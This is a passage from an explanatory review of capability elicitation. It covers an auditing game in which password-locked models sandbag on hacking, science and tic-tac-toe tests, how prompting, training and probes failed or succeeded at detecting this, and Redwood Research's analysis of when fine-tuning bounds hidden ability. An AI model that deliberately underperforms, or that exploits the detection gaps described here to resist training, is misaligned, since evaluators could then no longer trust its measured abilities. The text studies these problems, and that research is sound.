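| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to rate every sandbagging model at least 90% likely to be sandbagging and every harmless one at most 50% likely. By this standard, it judged one model correctly without training access and two with it. In the first phase, it concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Training access led it to correct its views of Cedar and Maple, but also to wrongly clear Oak.

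Taylor and colleagues call both results worse than chance. This is true but means little with five models, since coin tosses would get two or fewer right half the time. The percentages are also probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers. The reasons for the mistakes are more informative than their number.

The suspicious features mattered. In an earlier practice game, the harmless models were unmodified, and the blue team cleared all three. It also caught one of the two sandbagging models, which made mistakes that looked deliberate. But a model can raise a false alarm without behaving strangely, as Yew did. It computes the same function as the reference model, but the padding brings it to 73 billion parameters, and the blue team found its performance suspiciously poor for a model of that size.

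### Why prompting misled the team

Most of the first-phase judgements came from prompting. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen additions to the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), including psalms, offers of reward, the personas of famous scientists and instructions to do badly. The team reasoned that a psalm should not help a harmless model with chemistry, so if a psalm raised the score, the model had probably been holding back.

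But harmless models did improve with apparently unrelated prompts, and the prompts that helped varied from model to model. The reference model was so a poor guide to how much another harmless model should gain. Cedar, which was sandbagging on most of the tests, gained less from prompting than Yew and the reference model did.

Chance probably contributed too. The blue team used at most 100 questions per run, and with 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points for a model with a true accuracy of 50%. If the errors were independent, the best of sixteen useless prompts would beat the true score by about 9 points on average. Reusing the same questions makes the errors less independent and the effect smaller, but it is still a problem when looking for the largest gain. The blue team was right that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking puzzles, but its main evidence, an 8-point gain from a prompt,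 was weak.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues repeated the prompting experiments with more questions and three runs of each. Gains on tests where a model was sandbagging were not significantly different from gains on other tests. The sandbagging models generally gained more than the original models the red team had made them from, but an outside evaluator would rarely have a trusted original of similar ability for comparison.

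### Training on one demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team relied mainly on training each model on a single solved example from the test in question. The procedure had four steps:

1. Find a question that Claude Opus 4 consistently gets right and the model consistently gets wrong.
2. Train the model on one of Claude's successful answers for 64 epochs, meaning 64 passes over the same example.
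3. Test the model before training and after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 epochs.
4. Report the highest score.

The blue team trained on only one example because it expected this to stop a sandbagging model from underperforming while teaching a harmless one very little. Choosing the best epoch is reasonable for elicitation, since too little training may not stop the sandbagging and too much may damage the model. But like choosing the best prompt, it also favours scores that are high by chance. Because the untrained model is among the candidates, the reported gain can never be negative. An evaluator could avoid this bias by choosing the epoch on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

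The table gives the gains in percentage points, calculated from the rounded scores. For Cedar it also gives the gain from the password, which the blue team did not have. The blue team had no time to train on the hacking puzzles or tic-tac-toe, or to train Yew at all, so those results are from after the game.

| Test | Cedar: password | Cedar: training | Oak: training | Baobab: training | Maple: training | Yew: training | Reference: training |
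|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 15 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| BigCodeBench | 4 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Intercode CTF | 27 | 28 | 36 | – | – | 7 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 17 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 37 | 41 | – | 70 | 54 | – | 3 |

This worked very well as elicitation. Wherever Cedar or Oak was sandbagging, one demonstration raised the model's score above its score with the password. This agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' results on smaller locked models and extends them to hacking puzzles that take many steps.

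Training was less reliable for detecting sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the blue team continued to believe it was sandbagging there. The reference model also gained 10 points on BIG-Bench Hard, which made the team trust the method less. Taylor and colleagues think that training Yew would probably have cleared it of suspicion. That is plausible for the hacking puzzles, but Yew gained 9 points on GPQA Diamond, almost as much as the gain that kept Baobab under suspicion.

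With tic-tac-toe set aside, a threshold between 11 and 17 points would have sorted all five models correctly. This is encouraging, but one can only choose such a threshold after seeing the answers, and it would miss a model that hid just a few points. The measurements are also noisy. Yew and the reference model compute the same function, yet training raised one's BigCodeBench score by 0 points and the other's by 8. The training settings differed and Yew had extra layers to adjust, so the difference doesn't measure chance alone, but it does show how much a gain can depend on factors unrelated to hidden ability.

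### Oak gained more than it had hidden

Oak's results on the hacking puzzles show why a gain after training does not measure how much a model was hiding:

| Model and condition | Score on Intercode CTF |
|---|---|
| Oak by default | 28% |
| Oak with the password | 41% |
| The original model, before the red team changed it | 56% |
| Oak after training on one demonstration | 64% |
| The original model after the same kind of training | 63% |

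The password raised Oak's score by 13 points, and training raised it by 36. An evaluator who took 36 points as the amount hidden would have overestimated it almost threefold.

The 36 points fall into three parts. The password restores the first 13. The next 15 bring Oak back to the level of the original model. The red team had not meant to hide these, but found it hard to fine-tune models without damaging their use of tools. The password may also have unlocked Oak only partly. The last 8 points take Oak beyond the original model. They probably have little to do with the lock, since the original model itself gained about 6 points from the same kind of training.

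Training recovered 277% of the gap if the reference is Oak's score with the password, 129% if it is the original model's score, and 103% if it is the original model's score after training. The last reference seems the fairest because both models get the same training, but it requires a copy of the model from before anyone locked it.

Oak often failed puzzles because it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. The red team noted that software that accepted those calls might have closed the gap without any training. Some of the hidden performance may therefore have depended on the testing software as much as on the model.

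The 64% is the figure to use when assessing what Oak could do if misused, whatever had kept the score down before. Judging whether Oak was concealing its ability requires the 13 points, which training alone does not separate from the rest.

### Learning the moves in tic-tac-toe

The largest gains came from harmless models. Baobab's success rate at tic-tac-toe rose from 28% to 98% after training on one game, and Maple's from 5% to 59%. Neither had been hiding skill at the game, and the models they were derived from succeeded only 18% and 4% of the time, respectively.

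The opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, so a model that had seen one successful game could succeed again by copying the moves. The demonstration also showed how to use the game's tools, which would have reduced Maple's errors. Even without training, putting a successful game in the prompt raised Maple's success rate to 48%. The blue team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, partly because the small reference model already succeeded 97% of the time and so could not be used to measure how much a weaker player would gain from one.

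Very little information can produce this effect. A player makes at most five moves in a game of tic-tac-toe, and there are at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 ways to choose them, so a full set of moves takes under 10 bits. The distance to success is therefore tiny when measured in bits, even though the demonstration supplies the answer. An opponent that varied its moves would have been a better test.

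Cedar, by contrast, succeeded at tic-tac-toe 100% of the time after training on a single GPQA Diamond answer, a gain of 41 points. A science question contains no tic-tac-toe moves, so Cedar must already have been able to play.

### Training on other tasks and against refusals

Evaluators often have no solved example of the task they care about, so the blue team also tested whether training on one task would reveal ability on another. For Cedar it did. Training on the GPQA Diamond answer raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, in addition to the gain at tic-tac-toe. Training on tic-tac-toe did not improve Cedar's other scores much, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned a sequence of moves.

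The method failed on Oak, which was sandbagging only on the hacking puzzles. The blue team trained it on reasoning and programming, saw no improvement on the puzzles, and wrongly lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging on them from 75% to 45%. Training a model on a task where it already does its best doesn't push it to change its behavior on other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations from one subject usually improved performance in others, but Oak shows that this cannot be relied on when a model underperforms selectively.

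Transfer between tasks was not a sure sign of sandbagging either. A single programming example raised the reference model's score on BIG-Bench Hard by 10 points, as much as an example from BIG-Bench Hard itself did.

The blue team also trained the models on about 4,000 examples of complying with harmful requests, in case the underperformance was disguised refusal. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the sandbagging models' scores did not improve, and most scores got worse. The team tried mixing in ordinary conversations to prevent the damage, but dropped that version because it raised the harmless reference model's score by 9 points. Earlier studies had restored performance by training against refusals, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used examples much closer to the tests. Such examples make success more likely, but they also make harmless models more likely to improve.

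### Removing underperformance without explaining it

Elicitation succeeds if it leaves no model underperforming, so it doesn't matter if a harmless model improves too. Detecting sandbagging also requires establishing why a model improved. In their commentary on the study, Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, write that password-locking is "not structurally different to benign under-elicitation", since in both cases the model does better under some other condition. They suggest that training a model to have a harmless habit may also have taught it the task, while the habit held its score down. Removing the habit would then produce a large gain even though nobody had hidden anything.

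Adding noise to the weights could help find underperformance, but it also failed to show whether the cause was the lock or accidental damage. After the game, the researchers divided each model's best score under noise by its score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was performing well. It correlated strongly (r = 0.74) with how far the model's score had fallen below the original model's, and the pattern was similar with and without the password.

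Looking inside the models gave somewhat better evidence about the cause. The blue team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise dishonesty. The probes gave high readings on Cedar across many tests, but the team did not trust them enough to act on this. The probes also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and failed to detect Oak's sandbagging.

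Asking the models has not solved the problem. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. The unmodified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from which the red team made both Cedar and Oak, wrongly answered yes to three. One of the three was about sandbagging on hacking tasks when tools are available, which is what Oak does. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained models to report behaviours they had learned, but Oak often reported its decoy habits alongside or instead of its sandbagging.

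For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the task before testing for dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This seems sensible, though it would leave the cause of any underperformance unknown. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

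It is uncertain how far the results extend beyond this game. Even with the practice game, there were only ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate how often a method succeeds or raises a false alarm. Both sandbagging models in the main game also came from the same base model. The team could not try again because, as *AuditBench* (2026) points out, people cannot repeat a blind audit once they know the answers. Real sandbagging might be harder to remove than a trained lock, but Taylor and colleagues note that it might also be easier to catch, because the model would have to reason about when to underperform.

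All the tests had answers that software could check. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no ideal answer to use as a demonstration, and training a reasoning model on another model's answers could disrupt its reasoning. Outside testers may not be able to train the model, which would leave them with the methods that did worst in this game.

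## Elicitation in evaluations of frontier models

Taylor and colleagues could compare each locked model with the model it came from. Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, have no such model to compare against, so they can only report the highest performance they elicited and how much effort they put into eliciting it.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Models generally improve when developers spend more computation on training them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use this to put very different methods on one scale. They define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a method in four steps:

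1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its score p without the method.
2. Measure its score p* with the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model of the same family would need to reach p* without the method.
4. Divide: CEG = C′ / C.

A CEG of 5 means that the method helps as much on that test as training with five times the compute. The definition assumes that training is always efficient, so C is the least compute needed to reach p.

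Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, and those results often gave only a lower bound on the CEG. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a search engine, a calculator and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG on those tests is above 20. The table gives some other estimates.

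| Method | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE (language understanding), lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
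| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT (training on instructions and human preferences) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative as a group.

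The CEG depends on the test as well as the method. If a method adds 10 points to a score and ten times the training compute would add 20, the CEG is 10^(10/20), or about 3. If ten times the compute would add only 5 points, the CEG is 10^(10/5), or 100. This probably explains the very large figure for InstructGPT, since making a model larger does little to teach it that a user's question calls for an answer. The figure does not show that InstructGPT was generally equivalent to a model with thousands of times the compute.

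Some of these gains also come from more than elicitation. A search engine supplies facts in the same way that the French–English dictionary supplied words, so Toolformer's score on factual questions doesn't show that its weights contain the answers. Multiplying the gains isn't safe either, because two methods with a CEG of 5 would give 25 together only if they fixed different problems. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much a combination can achieve, and they don't know how the gains change as models grow.

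In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, ran experiments on elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) summarises this work as showing that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. OpenAI's further post-training of GPT-4 improved the agent far more than METR's work on the agent's tools and scaffold did. An outside evaluator who works hard on a scaffold may therefore still miss capabilities that the developer can bring out a few months later by training the model further.

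### Current practice

AISI uses a protocol for its own tests that is meant to make elicitation less dependent on individual talent. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They check for leaked test answers and for differences between the questions used to develop a method and those used to measure it. They also look for glaring failures and fix them, which would have helped with Oak's badly formatted tool calls. They record failed methods as well as successful ones so that other teams don't repeat the failures. AISI still describes elicitation as partly a craft, and current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

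AISI also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of malicious users. These users differ in how well they can build a scaffold, whether they know enough about a subject to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing power they can afford. One model can therefore have several relevant scores on the same test.

Refusals are a further problem in tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that declines to answer gets the same mark as one that doesn't know. Developers often deal with this by testing a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. They report these results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Testing a helpful-only version removes one cause of low scores but perhaps not others. When the blue team in Taylor and colleagues' study trained models not to refuse, the sandbagging models' scores did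 not improve.

Open-weight models need a harsher test, since anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined and well-funded attacker might. The tuned model did worse in both areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI also compared the tuned model with existing open-weight models and found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biology capabilities available to attackers.

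This design tests only whether strong elicitation takes the model past a known reference, so it does not require finding the model's true ceiling. But "worst case" here means the worst that one skilled team achieved with 2025 methods. Later methods may elicit more, and a developer cannot recall weights once it has released them.

In Europe, elicitation has become part of regulation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art, and to minimising the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during tests. Their elicitation must at least match what realistic misusers could do, and the tools and scaffolds the model is expected to be used with. This standard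 rises as methods improve, which seems sensible, but it leaves room for argument about whether a particular evaluation met it.

### How the test software changed scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number that people needed when they first saw the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

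When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.51%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, but OpenAI was puzzled that the score was still so low, because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

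OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and it summarised old messages (compaction) instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

A more elaborate harness took the same model much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, called Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. If a game's score was below 80, the researchers ran it again with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which favours lucky runs a little. With Schema's score as the reference, OpenAI's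 two settings had recovered

(38.3 − 13.3) / (95.35 − 13.3) ≈ 30%

of the gap. OpenAI had tripled the score and still left most of the available improvement untouched.

A harness can also contain the solution. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill was evidently in the harness. ARC Prize bars custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the harness. This objection hardly applies to OpenAI's two settings, which give the model only its own earlier thoughts. Schema is harder to classify because it supplies a general way of investigating a game and leaves the model to find the rules, but its designers could study the public games while building it.

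In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table is based on ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and covers the semi-private games, which are not open to the public.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
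|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The difference between the two harnesses at a single effort setting can be more than twice the difference between their best scores, which are the figures people usually quote (62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter). Reasoning effort greatly affects the score with the Standard harness but barely affects it with the adapter. A plausible explanation is that a model that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again, so extra thinking on each turn adds little. The adapter's higher score did not come from spending more, because the adapter was cheaper at every effort setting. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,000 with the adapter and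 $26,000 without it.

It is unclear which column shows Astra's default behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. For users of those products, the adapter is the normal condition. On this view, the 37-point difference measures how far the Standard harness lowers the model's performance below its default. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a shared, minimal interface makes models from different companies comparable. It also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

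The human baseline partly justifies using the adapter, because people who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago. They did not have a code interpreter, though. ARC Prize also ran Astra in another harness that let the model write and run programs, and treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. ARC Prize now publishes both the Standard and the adapter scores, with labels, which seems the best solution.

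In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter. The difference between the best scores had fallen from 37.2 points to 29.7, but this is weak evidence that the gap is closing. The adapter score was already 99.9% in September and could barely rise, so any improvement with the Standard harness would shrink the difference.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. With the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The table on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives one figure per model, lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%.

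### Right once and right every time

Models can also have an ability and use it unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. Models answer each question in a single turn without tools, so the results don't depend on a harness.

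The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% with four tries per question. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the five models' average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the four-try score exceeded the consistent score by 7.6 to 80.1 points.

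Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time. An error rate of a few percent is therefore enough to produce a consistent score in the eighties. That error rate is easy to overlook in a single-try score of 97%, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to automate a task without checking every result.

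A starting question was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and the failure looked absurd to a human reviewer. The scores therefore describe known weak spots rather than a fair sample of everyday questions, and a typical user would probably see fewer mistakes.

Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the best models possess nearly all of these abilities, since a reasonable prompt can produce the right answer. It is less clear that they do under the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, which requires performance to hold up under small changes of wording. More elicitation may not help much, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved performance on visual perception far less than on text. A model that has misread a picture is unlikely to correct the mistake by thinking longer.

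### Older models and missing settings in published research

Companies and safety institutes try to elicit a model's best performance, but many academic studies test weaker models and don't report how the models were set up. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. They compared the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

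The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the frontier. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The lag has been growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of this lag is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave the date of their tests, and the researchers had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median lag was only 3.52 points. Authors who record their test dates may also be more careful to choose a current model, so the true lag for the whole literature could lie between 3.52 points and the overall estimate.

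Gringras and Salahshoor call this the publication elicitation gap, but they mostly measure differences between models, not between two scores of the same model. Their figures on reporting are more relevant to elicitation. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models, and only 2.2% of the abstracts, disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. GPT-6 Astra's score with the Standard harness could be 17.5% or 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, so a reader who didn't know the setting could learn very little from either number.

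About half of the abstracts (52.5%, after correcting for classification errors) drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor give the made-up example of a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who read only the abstract could reasonably conclude that current models can't diagnose patients.

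To illustrate how small shortfalls might compound, they consider nine aspects of a test, such as tools, prompts and reasoning. If the shortfall in each leaves 95% of a model's performance and the effects are independent, the test captures 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what the model can do. At 90% each, it captures 39%. The effects are unlikely to be independent. With the adapter, for instance, Astra performed almost as well without reasoning as with it, so turning reasoning off would have reduced its performance far less than the same change in the Standard harness.

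Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies. They say that a study's findings are not necessarily wrong because it tested models behind the frontier, and that some of the failures might persist in better models with better set-ups. They propose a 13-item checklist so that readers can at least see what a study tested.

### Whether training has narrowed the gap

Developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning than they did when Davidson and colleagues wrote their survey. If that training brings out what a model can already do, its default score should move closer to the best score it can achieve, and evaluators should gain less from further elicitation.

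There is good evidence that this has happened for simple prompting. Step-by-step reasoning had a CEG of over 9 in 2023, but Meincke and colleagues found that by 2025, asking reasoning models for it made little difference. Zhang and colleagues' soft prompts recovered most of the gains from reinforcement learning, which also suggests that this training had mostly made models do by default what they could already be made to do.

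People who think the gap is now small also note that developers train their models heavily to work as coding agents, because these agents earn them a lot of money. An outsider with a cleverer scaffold is therefore unlikely to do much better on similar tasks. Spending far more computation on each answer might still help. By one estimate, it could let current models do what later models will do in 6 to 12 months, but it would cost too much for most purposes.

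This argument is weaker for tasks that developers have trained for less. Software can check whether a program passes its tests, but it is much harder to grade how well an agent ran a small shop for a month. When agents make silly mistakes at such work, they may lack the ability, or nobody may have put much effort into eliciting it. One could get a rough upper estimate of a model's ability on messy tasks by assuming it could do as well on them as on the tasks it was trained for. How much skill would carry over is uncertain, so the estimate could be far too high, or too low if the model has an unusual talent for a messy task.

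ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest recent case of a large gap in a model that already reasoned by default. With OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, 57 points below its score with Schema. This comparison avoids the Standard harness, which may exaggerate the gap because it takes away memory that the model normally has. Some of the 57 points may come from Schema's use of programs as a tool, or from its designers' familiarity with the games, but a harness that contained none of the games' rules seems unlikely to account for all of them.

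That gap soon closed. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with only the settings that OpenAI uses in its products. The new model could do without a harness what GPT-5.6 Sol had done with an elaborate one about two months earlier, in July. The two sets of games differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is what we would expect if AISI is right that elicitation experiments can help forecast the abilities of later models. It also means that risk assessors can see one gap close quickly while new methods open another in the next model.

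A gap can also appear to shrink because evaluators' methods are falling behind the models. This could happen gradually, even if the models aren't deliberately concealing anything. As a partial check, researchers could apply today's best methods to a model from 6, 12 or 18 months ago and see how close it gets to the default performance of current models. A large improvement would show how much evaluators missed at the time. A small improvement would suggest that they missed little in that model, but the same methods might still not be good enough for newer ones.

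## From a measured gap to a judgement about access

Whether an ability is accessible depends on who is trying to reach it. That could be a user with text access, a customer who can fine-tune the model within a company's limits, or someone who holds the weights and has no such limits. An unusual input in ordinary use may also trigger behaviour that never appeared in testing, even when nobody is trying to produce it.

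Let M_A be the set of methods open to an actor A, and b the amount of money, time and skill that A can spend. The best score A can reach is then

s*(A, b) = max { score(m) : m ∈ M_A and cost(m) ≤ b }

Anything a user can get a model to do through text access, someone with the weights can also get it to do, because the same prompt will work. If a skilled team with the weights can't get a model to do something, a less skilled user with a chat window probably can't either, though this inference is less certain.

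Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how well attacks that use a model's weights predict what prompts can do. They used eight methods to suppress an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's knowledge of hazardous biology, then tried to restore it with five prompt-based attacks and six that changed the model's weights or internal states. Fine-tuning on a few examples generally restored more than the best prompt did, so they propose it as a conservative estimate of what untried prompts could do. They compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. But on the original, unsuppressed model, the best prompt raised the score from 70% to 75%, while the best change to the model raised it only to 71%. Evaluators should therefore try both and keep the higher score.

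### What people could extract and what inputs could unlock

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most people could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or training it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates the most the model might do if something in its deployment unlocks behaviour absent from the tests.

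A developer can estimate an upper limit on what people could extract from a model by having a red team stand in for them and comparing the two groups' labour and skill. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse the model. The team doesn't need to outperform the whole open-source community, because it can read the same published methods as the terrorists. But the comparison holds only while methods stay roughly fixed. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve, whereas one that has released them would need a team able to stand in for all future researchers, which doesn't exist.

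To judge what deployment inputs could unlock, a developer needs a stand-in for the model, usually a version trained to perform as well as it can on the task. A large red team is not enough, because a hundred people could write prompts for a password-locked model without finding the password, and an input in deployment could then contain it.

Redwood Research allows that prompting a helpful-only model may be enough in some cases. If the model tends to avoid harmful tasks in general, this will probably show up during helpful-only training, which can then remove the tendency. Training could miss sandbagging on only a few important tests, so the developer also has to argue that such sandbagging is unlikely. The developer could argue that the model cannot work out how to sandbag, or that its scores follow the trend of earlier models and fall as questions get harder, as one would expect from an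 honest attempt.

In January 2025, Redwood Research judged that models could barely do the reasoning needed to resist training. That argument has weakened since Jang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that frontier models' resistance to training is limited mainly by a low tendency to act on such reasoning, not by an inability to do it.

### The premises behind fine-tuning tests

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on one set of tasks and measure it on another. If it still scores badly, the evaluator would like to conclude that it won't do much better in use. In Redwood Research's analysis, this requires three premises:

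1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Underperforming makes the training signal worse, which means a higher loss or a lower reward.
3. When underperforming makes the signal worse, training removes it.

**The training tasks may not include those on which the model underperforms.** Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only on collusion with other AI systems, there is a 50% chance that this task is left out of training. Adding training tasks reduces this risk, but slowly. If the model underperforms on 1% of a large pool of tasks, a random training set of 50 will include none of those tasks about 61% of the time (0.99^50), and a set of 300 about 5% of the time. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had this problem with Oak, which underperformed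 on hacking puzzles while the team trained it on other things.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately choose training tasks that differ from the test tasks. Even GPT-2 could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt, so training a model to do exactly that would reveal little about what it could do before. Training on less similar tasks reduces the risk of teaching the model the answer, but makes it easier for the model to keep underperforming on the test.

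Long answers create another mismatch between training and test, even when the questions come from the same pool. In supervised training, the model predicts each token of an answer that someone else wrote, whereas in the test it continues its own text. A model that can recognise its own text could imitate the demonstrations well and still underperform when it writes its own answers. Redwood Research suggests splicing human passages into the model's answers at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict who wrote the next token. The problem hardly arises for multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers.

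**The training signal may not penalise underperformance.** This happens when human graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the model's best, or when demonstrators are weaker than the model. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* gives a useful rule for demonstrations. If they reach a score q, and the model could imitate demonstrators of any standard up to a score m, training should bring the model to about

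min(q, m)

An evaluator learns more about a trained model's limit when the model fails to match good demonstrators than when it succeeds. Suppose the demonstrators score 70%. If the model scores 55%, its limit is probably below 70%. If it scores 70%, its limit could be 70% or 95%, and the evaluator can't tell which.

The rule assumes that a good strategy for people is also good for the model, which is often false. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. A model made to imitate the experts might do worse than with its own approach. Demonstrators can partly make up for being weaker by working longer, for instance by spending a week on an action the model produces in five minutes.

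**Training may not remove the underperformance it penalises.** A few good demonstrations should be enough to close the gap, because "do not hold back" is a simple rule and it may take little information to distinguish test inputs from the inputs on which the model does its best. But good demonstrations take a lot of work to produce, and an evaluator may not have even a few. Underperformance on a rare task is also hard to remove because it barely affects the average loss, and that task may be the dangerous one.

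Training can also fail to converge. Redwood Research considers a future model that learns on the job by updating an internal memory. Its ability to learn over a month might emerge from training on tasks that last days. Training it directly on month-long tasks could fail because gradient methods become unreliable over very long sequences. The model would then have an ability in deployment that the evaluator could not train it to show in a test.

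Experiments with locked models only partly test these premises. They can show that a method restores a score researchers have already seen, but they can't test an ability that nobody has yet elicited. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform in the experiment meant to validate the method.

### Hubinger's more confident view

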